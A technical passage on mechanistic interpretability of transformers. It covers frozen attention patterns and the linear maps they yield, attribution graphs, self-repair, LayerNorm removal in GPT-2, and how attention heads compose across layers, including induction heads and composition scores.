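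$$\phi(\tilde{f}) = \sum_\text{scales} \big( \phi'(m)\, D + \phi''(m)\, D_1 D_2 \big) + \text{residual},$$

where $m$ is a local average of the entries and $D$, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are differences between averages at neighbouring scales. A decomposition of this kind exists for any sufficiently smooth function, and softmax is still present in the factors $\phi'$ and $\phi''$.

The claim of invariance comes from a corollary that replaces both factors with 1. To justify this, Fasina and colleagues assume that the model's loss goes to zero as the differences $D$ grow without limit. They then argue that the average $m$ goes to zero and that both factors equal $e^0 = 1$. But $e^0$ is the derivative of the exponential function at 0, whereas the derivative of a softmax weight with respect to its own score is $A_j(1 - A_j)$, which never exceeds ¼. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion,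 because the differences grow without limit but are supposed to reproduce attention weights, which cannot exceed 1.

Fasina and colleagues compared the decomposition with softmax by eye on two randomly chosen heads, one from a language model with 128 heads and one from an image model with 144. The results visibly differed, and the team noted that softmax flattened some structure that the decomposition kept, especially in the language model. By their definition, the matrices they extracted had already passed through softmax once, so the test did not start from raw scores. They acknowledged that reordering destroys a head's original structure and that the smooth matrix matches the original only up to large constants.

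Softmax preserves the ranking of keys for each query, since a higher score always means a higher weight, but it does not preserve relations between queries. For example, the score rows (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) are far apart, so a method that groups queries by their scores could separate them, even though their attention weights are identical.

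## Holding attention weights fixed

A head's output is exactly linear in the attended vectors when its attention weights are constant. Researchers can hold the weights constant by recording the attention pattern on one text and reusing it, which they call freezing attention. Many methods for tracing computations inside language models rely on this.

### Running the model twice

In the second run of the thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues, the heads skip their queries, keys and softmax and use the patterns $A^h$ from the first run. For a toy model with one attention layer, no MLPs and no normalisation, the second run computes

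$$\text{logits} = \Big( \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E \Big)\, t,$$

where $t$ stacks the tokens of the text, each written as a vector with a 1 in that token's entry and 0 elsewhere. The first term is the direct path from each token to the prediction at its own position. Everything in the brackets is constant, so each token makes its own contribution to the logits and the contributions add up. A second attention layer only inserts another constant matrix, so the function remains linear.

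We can then change the text while keeping the attention patterns. Suppose the text is "Mr Silva arrived. Everyone greeted Mr", and a head at the final "Mr" attends to "Silva" and copies it. If we replace "Silva" with "Costa", the frozen head copies "Costa", as the real head probably would. If we replace the first "Mr" with "Dr", the frozen head still copies "Silva", but the real head may have attended to "Silva" only because it came after "Mr". Freezing therefore works for changes to the information a head moves, but can fail for changes that affect where the head attends.

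### Three meanings of "linearise"

Researchers use "linearise" for three different operations. Freezing the attention pattern reproduces a head's output exactly on the recorded text. Taking the full derivative, including softmax's, gives the exact effect of infinitely small changes. Replacing softmax with another function, such as the small-score formula from the previous section, guarantees neither. The modified head usually isn't linear either, since its weights still depend on the residual stream and still multiply the values.

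The first two operations differ by one term. For a position $j$ before $i$, the full derivative of the head's output is

$$\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial x_j} = A_{ij} W_{OV} \;+\; A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\,\frac{x_i^T W_{QK}}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}}, \qquad \bar{x}_i = \sum_m A_{im} x_m.$$

Freezing the attention weights keeps only the first term of the derivative. The second term arises because a change in $x_j$ also changes its score, which moves attention towards or away from it. If the head is saturated on position $j$, then $\bar{x}_i$ is nearly equal to $x_j$ and the second term nearly vanishes. Freezing the weights therefore gives almost correct derivatives for saturated heads, although a large enough change in $x_j$ can still move the attention elsewhere.

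The small head from the earlier sections is not saturated. Its output at the third position is (0, 0.31), and the table shows how the second coordinate changes as the first residual vector grows.

| Method | $x_1 = (1, 0)$ | $x_1 = (1.1, 0)$ | $x_1 = (2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real head | 0.31 | 0.45 | 2.75 |
| Frozen pattern | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Full derivative | 0.31 | 0.44 | 1.63 |
| Small-score formula instead of softmax | 0.67 | 0.88 | 3.56 |

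The full derivative at the starting point is 1.32, and freezing the attention weights gives 0.49, so the frozen head misses almost two thirds of the effect even for tiny changes. The small-score formula is already wrong at the starting point, but it comes closest for the largest change because its weights still respond to the scores.

Freezing the attention weights can also give the wrong output when the changed position has a value of 0. Doubling the third position's vector to (2, 2) keeps its value at 0, so the frozen output stays at 0.31. In the real head, doubling the vector also changes the scores from 2, 1 and 3 to 4, 2 and 12. The third position then receives nearly all the attention, and the output falls below 0.001.

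### Exact linear maps of whole models

The same method works for the other nonlinear parts of a transformer, because each can be written as its input multiplied by a factor that depends on the input. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ is $x \cdot x$. Holding one factor fixed at 3 gives the linear map $3x$, which returns the correct value of 9 at $x = 3$. Multiplying the input by the derivative, which is 6 there, gives 18 instead.

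Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, applied the trick to entire language models. For a given text, Golden froze the attention patterns, the denominators in RMSNorm and, in models with SwiGLU, the factor $\text{SiLU}(W_\text{gate}\,x)$ in each MLP layer. The derivative of the frozen model consists of one matrix $J_i$ for each input token. Models without biases then satisfy

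$$y = \sum_i J_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ are the token embeddings and $y$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the next token.

Golden tested this equation on models from six families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. The error was about one millionth of the output's size in 32-bit arithmetic and about one thousandth in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying the ordinary derivatives by the input did not reproduce the output, just as multiplying the derivative of x² at x = 3 by 3 gives 18 rather than 9.

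The close match follows from algebra, so it is weak evidence that the matrices explain anything. The same text also has many exact maps. One entry of a SwiGLU layer is $\text{sigmoid}(g)\, g\, u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different linear readings of the residual stream. Golden freezes $\text{sigmoid}(g)\,g$ and attributes the whole product to $u$. Freezing $\text{sigmoid}(g)\,u$ instead would attribute it to $g$ and give the output just as exactly.

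Golden notes that the matrices become very different a short distance from the recorded input, but considers this less important for language models because their inputs are discrete tokens. However, replacing one token with another usually changes the input embeddings by a large amount, so matrices that are exact for one text may not predict what the model does with a slightly different one.

The better evidence comes from the content of the matrices. They have very low effective rank, and their main singular vectors often correspond to relevant words. Llama 3.2 3B, for example, continues "The bridge out of Marin is the" with "most". The words for this prompt's matrix include "bridge" and "Marin" on the input side and "most" on the output side. Golden also computed a matrix for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer and mixed its output into the model's processing of other texts. Qwen 3 8B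 then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden presents these as pilot results, with one example for each of three models.

Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, wrote out the frozen transformer as a formula. If we stack the residual vectors of all positions in one long vector, a frozen attention layer is the matrix $\mathcal{A} = \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$. Normalisation becomes a matrix that contains the recorded denominators. For an MLP layer with activation function $\phi$, they write $\phi(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{z}\, z$ and record the ratio. One attention layer and the MLP layer after it then give

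$$\mathcal{T} = (\mathcal{I} + \mathcal{M}\mathcal{L}_2)(\mathcal{I} + \mathcal{A}\mathcal{L}_1),$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the identity, $\mathcal{M}$ is the MLP layer, and $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the normalisations before the two layers. Apart from biases, the whole transformer is the product of these matrices. For 128 tokens and a residual stream of width 768, the product has about 9.7 billion entries. Atad and colleagues therefore compute only the part for one output position, by differentiating the frozen model as Golden does. Memory limited their tests to models of at most about a billion parameters.

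In the main test, they ranked input tokens by their influence in the linear map, masked up to 30% of them starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how much the model's final representation changed. A larger change means a better ranking. The baselines averaged or multiplied attention matrices across layers, and some also used the lengths of the vectors that attention moves between positions, as Kobayashi and colleagues had done. Scores are comparable only within a row.

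| Model and task | Best linear-map score | Best baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base, image classification | 0.82 | below 0.6 |
| BERT, film reviews | 0.158 | below 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 270M, sentiment of film reviews | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| Pythia-1B, next token | 3.708 | 3.708 |
| Phi-1.5, next token | 0.892 | 0.934 |

For next-token prediction, the full linear map did no better than a simple average over heads and layers. Atad and colleagues suggest that the test is less informative here because these predictions depend mostly on nearby tokens. The Gemma result supports this, since Gemma processes text in one direction, as Pythia and Phi do, but was used to judge whole reviews. These tests left out the biases, so the maps were not exact.

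Atad and colleagues prove a bound on the error when the input $X$ changes by $\epsilon$:

$$\|\mathcal{T}_X(X + \epsilon) - \mathcal{F}(X + \epsilon)\| \;\le\; \|\mathcal{T}_X\|\,\|\epsilon\| + \|\mathcal{F}(X + \epsilon) - \mathcal{F}(X)\|,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the real transformer. The last term is the true change in the output, which is also the error we would make by assuming that the output does not change at all. The bound is larger than that, so it does not show that the linear map is a good local approximation.

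In their other experiment, Atad and colleagues did test the frozen maps on new inputs. They averaged the maps from three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school" or "doctor" and "hospital", and applied the average to other subjects. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier used full derivatives to find a linear map for a relation. In Pythia-1B, the averaged frozen maps matched the model's own answers more often than the derivative method did on most relations, though both were close to chance on some, such as the typical age of people in an occupation. The comparison may favour the frozen maps, because Hernandez and colleagues designed their method for vectors from middle layers and here it had to start from the input embeddings.

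### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation divides one output number, such as a logit, among the inputs so that the shares add up to that number. It works backwards through the network and splits the relevance of each component among the components that feed it. If we treat attention weights as constants, a head's output along a direction $u$ splits by position:

$$u^T h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u^T W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

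In the small head, the output of 0.31 is the sum of 0.49 from the first position, −0.18 from the second and 0 from the third. Multiplying each input by its derivative in the frozen head gives the same contributions. Projecting Atad and colleagues' linear map onto one logit also gives such contributions for a whole model.

This rule gives no relevance to queries and keys, so the third position gets a share of 0, even though its query determined all the weights. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead sends part of the relevance back through softmax.

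### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows the steps by which a model arrives at one prediction. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, first train a cross-layer transcoder, a substitute for the MLP layers that consists of millions of features. Each feature reads one direction of the residual stream at one layer, becomes active if the reading exceeds a threshold, and then contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Only about 90 to 240 features are active on an average token, and people can describe many of them in words.

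The substitute is far from perfect. In an 18-layer research model, a transcoder with 10 million features reproduced the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the transcoder's errors back in as constants, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. The resulting model matches the original exactly on that prompt, and each feature's input is a plain sum,

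$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$. (Token embeddings and error terms contribute in the same way.) The weight $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ that do not pass through another feature. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or goes through a head, which multiplies the vector by $A_{ij} W_{OV}$. The products $a_s w_{s \to t}$ are the connections drawn in the graph.

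For example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features for the correct letter in each position of the acronym, which then promote "DAG". A full graph can have millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth.

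Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by switching off features one at a time and measuring the effects on later features. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect averaged 0.72. They also compared how the frozen model and the original responded to the same changes. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The errors grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the response, which the researchers attribute to the frozen denominators.

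In all of these tests, however, the original model also ran with frozen attention patterns, so the tests could not detect errors that come from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that under these conditions the direct connections between features are almost certain to pass. The tests mainly check indirect effects, where one feature acts on another through a third. The 0.72 therefore measures how well the graphs work when attention does not change, and the agreement could be lower when it does.

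### Why the head looked there

The main objection to frozen attention is that it explains what a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph shows a strong direct connection from "Sally" in the first sentence to the prediction, but it leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model found that word. The model presumably looked for what came after the earlier "Aunt".

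A multiple-choice question has the same problem. When asked which year the Second World War ended, the model picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to features at option B but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found three features by hand that are active on correct answers, and their interventions showed that these features matter. Even in the successful "DAG" example, the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns.

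Ameisen and colleagues defend freezing attention patterns because it lets one study the patterns' effects first and their causes later. They chose case studies in which attention was not central, and reported that in many other cases the missing information about those causes made their graphs "essentially useless". Kamath and colleagues, also at Anthropic, repeated that judgement four months later and pointed out a second gap. A connection between two features sums over all heads, so the graph does not show which heads carried the information. Their method explains the patterns by breaking attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, and separately computes how much each head contributed to each connection.

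### Self-repair

Freezing patterns also prevents later heads from reacting to an experiment, since their reactions can change its result. Kamath and colleagues observed this with the "Aunt Sally" prompt. They selected the roughly 3–10% of heads that did most to carry information from "Sally" to the final "Aunt". They then removed, from the keys of these heads only, the features that mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. The model stopped answering "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. When they froze the patterns of all other heads, they got the same effect by altering fewer than half as many heads.

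Their proposed explanation is self-repair, the tendency of a network to compensate when one of its parts stops working. If one head no longer attends to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to do so. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit of the right answer, and a later head B adds 1.5, but only if A's contribution is missing. Removing A then lowers the logit by 0.5. If we freeze B's attention pattern, B cannot compensate, and the logit falls by 2.

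The first number measures how much the model depends on A, and the second measures how much A contributed on this text. Experiments with frozen attention patterns measure something closer to the second, so they can make a component seem more necessary than it is. Kamath and colleagues' comparison fits self-repair well, because the other heads' reactions worked against the intervention. But they reported it for only one prompt and left closer study to later work.

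Normalisation can produce a similar effect without any change in attention. Suppose the final residual vector is (3, −3) and one head contributed (1, −1) of that. The standard deviation is 3, so the normalised vector is (1, −1), and with the denominator held fixed, the head accounts for a third of the normalised vector. Removing the head's output leaves (2, −2), which also normalises to (1, −1), so the head's real direct effect is zero. Cases like this help explain why Baroni and colleagues found such large errors in estimates that hold the denominator fixed.

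### Removing layer normalisation

A model without layer normalisation would have no denominators to freeze, so a head with a frozen pattern would be linear in the residual stream itself, and its scores would be exactly bilinear apart from biases. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, Heimersheim (2024) converted GPT-2 Small into such a model by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens. Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, then extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2.

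Baroni and colleagues replace each standard deviation with a constant, its average over a batch of text. They start with the MLP layers, continue with the attention layers, and finish with the normalisation before the unembedding. In each attention layer, they treat the input to the queries and keys separately from the input to the values, which makes training more stable. Most of the failures still came from the value side. They also add a penalty that keeps the standard deviation similar across positions, and without it the method did not work for the larger models.

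As a control, Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of each model for the same number of steps with normalisation left in place. On held-out web text, the control for GPT-2 Small had a loss of 3.013, compared with 3.080 for the version without normalisation. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so normalisation seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

Part of the benefit may come from confidence neurons, which sit in the last MLP layer and write large vectors that affect all logits about equally. This shift alone would not change the predicted probabilities, but a large vector also raises the standard deviation that normalisation divides by, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less confident. If that standard deviation were frozen, these neurons would appear to do almost nothing. Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest ones with its average increased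 the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without normalisation, which was also more confident overall.

Removing normalisation changes the model in other ways too. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the residual vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, several times that of other positions. Without normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token falls by much less, from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the new models as stand-ins for the originals.

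So far the method covers only GPT-2. Many newer models also normalise their queries and keys, so making their scores bilinear would require removing those denominators too.

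## How heads combine across layers

A head in a later layer reads a residual stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads. Those outputs can change what the later head moves by altering its values, or where it attends by altering its queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues called these effects value, query and key composition. If the attention patterns are held fixed, only value composition remains, and it is the only one of the three that reduces to a product of matrices.

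### Expanding a model into paths

Take a model with two attention layers and no MLPs, biases or normalisation. For given attention patterns, each layer multiplies the stacked residual vectors by the identity plus a sum over its heads:

$$\text{logits} = (\text{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\text{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\text{Id} \otimes W_E)\; t.$$

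Multiplying out the brackets turns this product of layers into a sum of paths from the input tokens $t$ to the logits:

$$\text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E \;+\; \sum_{h_2,\,h_1} \big(A^{h_2} A^{h_1}\big) \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E\big).$$

The direct path goes through no head, so it can only encode which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The middle sum contains the paths through a single head in either layer. The last sum contains the paths through one head in each layer. With 12 heads per layer, the expansion has 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms.

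### Value composition and virtual heads

Each term in the last sum has the form of an ordinary head, with attention pattern $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$ and output-value map $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$. Elhage and colleagues called it a virtual attention head. Its pattern is a legitimate one, because each row of the product is a weighted average of rows of $A^{h_1}$, so its weights are non-negative and sum to 1. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token (and the first position attends to itself), then

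$$A^{h_2} A^{h_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The third position now receives information from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend to the previous token but none that attend two tokens back, and suggested that virtual heads may already move information that distance.

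A virtual head has an effect only if the later head reads from the part of the residual stream that the earlier head writes to. Each head uses only a small part of the stream, so two heads can easily use parts that barely overlap, and $W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1}$ is then close to zero.

### Query and key composition

Let $x_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and let $o_i = \sum_h \sum_m A^h_{im} W_{OV}^h x_m$ be everything the first layer added there. A second-layer head then computes the score

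$$\sqrt{d_\text{head}}\; s_{ij} = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + o_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + x_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j + o_i^T W_{QK}\, o_j.$$

The second term is query composition, the third is key composition, and the last combines both. If we fix the first layer's attention patterns, every term is bilinear in the embeddings.

The terms add up inside the later head's softmax, however, so none of them has its own attention pattern. Suppose a query has ten keys, all with a score of 0, and two terms each add 3 to the same key's score. That key's weight is 0.10 with neither term, 0.69 with one and 0.98 with both. Whichever term we add first contributes 0.59 and the other contributes 0.29, so neither has a fixed share. Value composition doesn't have this problem, because two successive moves of a vector combine into a single move.

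### The induction head

The best-known use of key composition is the induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token that followed it. After "A B … A", it raises the logit of B, which helps a model finish a name such as "Dursley" when the name appears again.

A small construction shows how it works. Suppose the text is a start token followed by A, B, C and A. Each residual vector has two blocks, one for the current token and one that is empty at first, and each token $t$ has its own unit vector $e_t$, perpendicular to the others. In the first layer, a previous-token head copies the current-token block of the position before into the empty block:

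$$W_{OV}^\text{prev} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The residual vector at B becomes $(e_B, e_A)$, so B's position now holds the information that A came before it. The induction head in the second layer compares the current-token block of the query with the previous-token block of each key:

$$W_{QK} = 6\sqrt{d_\text{head}} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Because the previous-token head gives position $j - 1$ all its weight, the key-composition term of the score is

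$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^\text{prev}\, x_{j-1}}{\sqrt{d_\text{head}}} = 6\; x_i^T \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} x_{j-1}.$$

The product of the two matrices matches each token with positions whose preceding token is the same. For the final A, the score is 6 at B, whose preceding token is also A, and 0 at the other four positions. Softmax gives B a weight of 0.99. If the induction head's output-value map copies the current-token block with a factor of 5, it raises B's logit by 4.95 and no other logit by more than 0.03. Without the previous-token head, all five scores would be 0, and the induction head would raise A's logit twice as much as B's.

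| Step | Operation | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head attends from B to the first A | Softmax | Nonlinear, but almost constant because it depends on position |
| It writes A's identity at B's position | $W_{OV}^\text{prev}$ | Linear |
| Induction head scores B against the final A | $W_{QK} W_{OV}^\text{prev}$ | Bilinear |
| It turns the scores into weights | Softmax | Nonlinear |
| It raises the logit of B | $W_U W_{OV}$ | Linear |

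How well the head works depends on the number of tokens in the text as well as on the matrices, because softmax normalizes the scores across tokens. With 1,000 other tokens, a score of 6 would give B a weight of only 0.29, and B would need a score of about 11.5 to get a weight of 0.99.

The example is also relevant to whether attention weights explain predictions. The induction head gives the first A almost no attention, even though that token determines where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues noted that gradients can also miss the token's role if the head is saturated.

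"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested this account of induction heads on a trained two-layer model. On a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, the heads still attended to the right positions. In every induction head, the matrix that matches tokens and the matrix that copies them both had almost entirely positive eigenvalues. The heads were chosen by the size of their key composition, which does not make eigenvalues positive, so the second test was not circular.

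Trained circuits are often more complicated than the construction. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that several previous-token and induction heads can work together, and the circuit it examines also includes a head that attends to the current token. Other models have a first-layer head that attends slightly further back, which Elhage and colleagues think allows matches on longer sequences. If the query carries information about the token one position before its own, and the key carries information about the token two positions before its own, the last term of the score can compare those two tokens.

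*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) reports a variation in masked diffusion language models, which fill in blanks using the text on both sides. Some first-layer heads in these models attend from the blank to the token on its left, and others attend to the token on its right. Removing either kind shifts the prediction towards the answer that the other kind supports.

### The composition score

To find out which heads compose without running the model, Elhage and colleagues multiplied their matrices and measured the size of the product. For key composition the score is

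$$\frac{\big\| W_{QK}^{h_2}\, W_{OV}^{h_1} \big\|_F}{\big\| W_{QK}^{h_2} \big\|_F\; \big\| W_{OV}^{h_1} \big\|_F},$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{h_2}$ instead, and value composition uses $W_{OV}^{h_2}$. The score lies between 0 and 1, but real heads should stay far from 1. Suppose an earlier head writes into exactly the 64 dimensions that a later head reads, and each matrix has 64 equal singular values. The score is then only $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. Randomly oriented heads in a 768-dimensional stream score about $1/\sqrt{768} = 0.036$, which is why Elhage and colleagues subtracted a random baseline.

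A high score means that a later head could read what an earlier one writes, but not that it does so on real text. The earlier head may write nothing along the shared directions, or may write at positions the later head does not attend to. If the earlier head writes the same vector at every position, softmax cancels the effect of key composition. The score also has no sign, so an earlier head that makes a later head attend less to matching tokens can score the same as one that makes it attend more.

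Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add that a few large singular values can dominate the score. They also found that the score changes substantially under standard simplifications of the weights that don't affect the model's predictions, so a low score is not conclusive either.

Franco and Crovella observed that in GPT-2 Small, most earlier heads write at least something into the query or key subspace of each later head. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that pairs of heads known to interact in that model did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

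Merullo and colleagues got a clearer signal by splitting each earlier head into 64 rank-one parts, one per singular value, and scoring each part separately. In one head that helps GPT-2 avoid repeating the wrong name, a single part scored five standard deviations above the average part. Deleting the highest-scoring part of such a head usually weakened the later head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. The method worked for query and value composition but not for key composition, which induction heads depend on.

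Yamagiwa and colleagues instead discard the singular values. Their projection kernel measures only how much the subspace one head writes to overlaps with the subspace another reads:

$$\text{PK} = \big\| U_1^T U_2 \big\|_F^2,$$

where the columns of $U_1$ and $U_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. If the subspaces share exactly $k$ directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the kernel equals $k$. For GPT-2 Small it ranges from 0 to 64, with about 5.3 expected by chance.

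They ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads from different layers of GPT-2 Small and checked whether heads with a known role in the Mary-and-John task came near the top. The table gives the average precision of each ranking. Since 36 of the 144 heads have such a role, a random ranking would have an average precision of roughly 0.25.

| Type of composition | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
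| Query | 0.227 | 0.446 |
| Key | 0.352 | 0.451 |
| Value | 0.215 | 0.289 |

The composition score did no better than chance for queries and values. The kernel did better, but the test checks only whether the right heads appear, not whether the ranking pairs them correctly. The kernel may also count overlaps that carry almost no information, because it treats a head's weakest direction like its strongest.

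### The correction to the 2021 figure

Elhage and colleagues originally reported that the only significant composition in their two-layer model was key composition between one previous-token head and several induction heads. Chris Olah, a coauthor, later explained that the figure behind this claim came from faulty code. The code should have computed the norm of $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the earlier one. To save time, it moved matrices from one end of the product to the other and computed, for example, the norm of $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$.

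This reordering leaves the trace and the nonzero eigenvalues unchanged, but not the Frobenius norm. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

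The reordered product contains $W_V W_Q^T$, which compares what the earlier head picks up with what the later head uses for its query. In an induction head, both are a token's identity, so the faulty measure was large. If the later head's query used a different kind of information from what the earlier head picked up, the measure could be zero even though the heads composed, so the code in effect detected induction and filtered out other composition.

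In the corrected figure, key composition with the previous-token head is as important as before. But two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens, which fits the idea that some heads match longer sequences. The tests on random tokens and eigenvalues did not use the faulty calculation.

### Removing paths by length

The 144 virtual heads could matter together even if their individual scores are small. Elhage and colleagues tested this by limiting how many heads a path could go through while keeping the attention patterns frozen.

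The first run with frozen patterns saves each head's output but adds nothing to the residual stream, so the loss reflects only the direct path. Every head has read only the embeddings, so the saved outputs are the single-head terms. Adding them to the residual stream in a second run gives the loss for paths through at most one head. In that run, the second-layer heads read the first layer's outputs and produce the two-head terms for the third run. The drop in loss from one run to the next measures how much the longer paths contribute.

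The two-head paths reduced the loss only slightly. Most of the reduction came from single heads, especially those in the second layer. Elhage and colleagues concluded that one can largely ignore virtual heads in this model, but stressed that the test does not measure query and key composition, because the recorded attention patterns already contain their effects. An induction head therefore counts as a single-head path here, even though it depends on another head.

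The result also covers just one small model without MLPs, and an average loss can hide paths that matter only in rare texts. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) found the opposite in an even smaller model, with two layers of one head each, trained only to pick out the name that occurs once. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%, from its values by 93% and from its keys by 27%. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so the first two changes must have pushed the model toward wrong answers as well as depriving it of information. The percentages therefore overstate how much each route contributed, but value composition clearly mattered.

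### How the number of paths grows

At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream or goes through one of $H$ heads, so a model with $L$ attention layers has $(H + 1)^L$ paths. The attention layers of the smallest GPT-2 give these numbers:

| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| Any number | about 23 trillion |

Scores have even more terms, because each path on the query side pairs with every path on the key side. For a head in the last layer, that makes about $3 \times 10^{24}$ pairs.

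Elhage and colleagues thought virtual heads might be more important in larger models because there are so many of them, and because a normal head, with its 64 dimensions, is larger than necessary for moving something small, such as whether a text is in the past tense. But the number of possible paths is not evidence that a model uses them, and layer normalisation makes it hard to compare the strengths of paths that go through different layers.

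### Composition in larger models

Researchers therefore usually trace connections on particular texts instead of listing all paths. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) hold attention weights and MLP activations at their recorded values and split each later component's input into contributions from earlier components. For key composition, they measure how much an earlier component's contribution to the score varies across keys. Unlike the composition score, this measure excludes contributions that softmax would cancel.

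They tested the measure on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each component, they added up its influence on all later attention heads, then removed its output from the input of those heads and recorded how much the model's predictions got worse. Within a layer, the rank correlation between total influence and the damage to predictions was 0.86 in the largest model. Across all sizes, and including the same test for MLP layers, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the measure identifies influential components. But the test adds up all of a component's connections, so it does not check whether the measure finds the right partner for each head.

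Most of the evidence for individual connections comes from GPT-2 Small, where Wang and colleagues mapped the heads behind the Mary-and-John task in 2023. That circuit uses all three kinds of composition. Previous-token heads feed the keys of induction heads. Induction heads and heads that detect repeated tokens feed the values of inhibition heads, which feed the queries of the heads that copy a name to the output.

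On 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues found each of these connections in at least 95% of cases, with a median rank of 3 or better among the possible earlier heads. The method also distinguished inputs to the queries from inputs to the keys, since at the name-copying heads, inhibition heads ranked first for the queries but tenth for the keys. These rankings exclude the first layer, whose components score high whether or not a name repeats. A large contribution therefore does not prove that a component matters for the task.

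Tests of the induction circuit in larger models are less decisive. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* removed eight or nine previous-token heads from three models and measured how often each model still continued a repeated artificial sequence correctly.

| Model | Before | Previous-token heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
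| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

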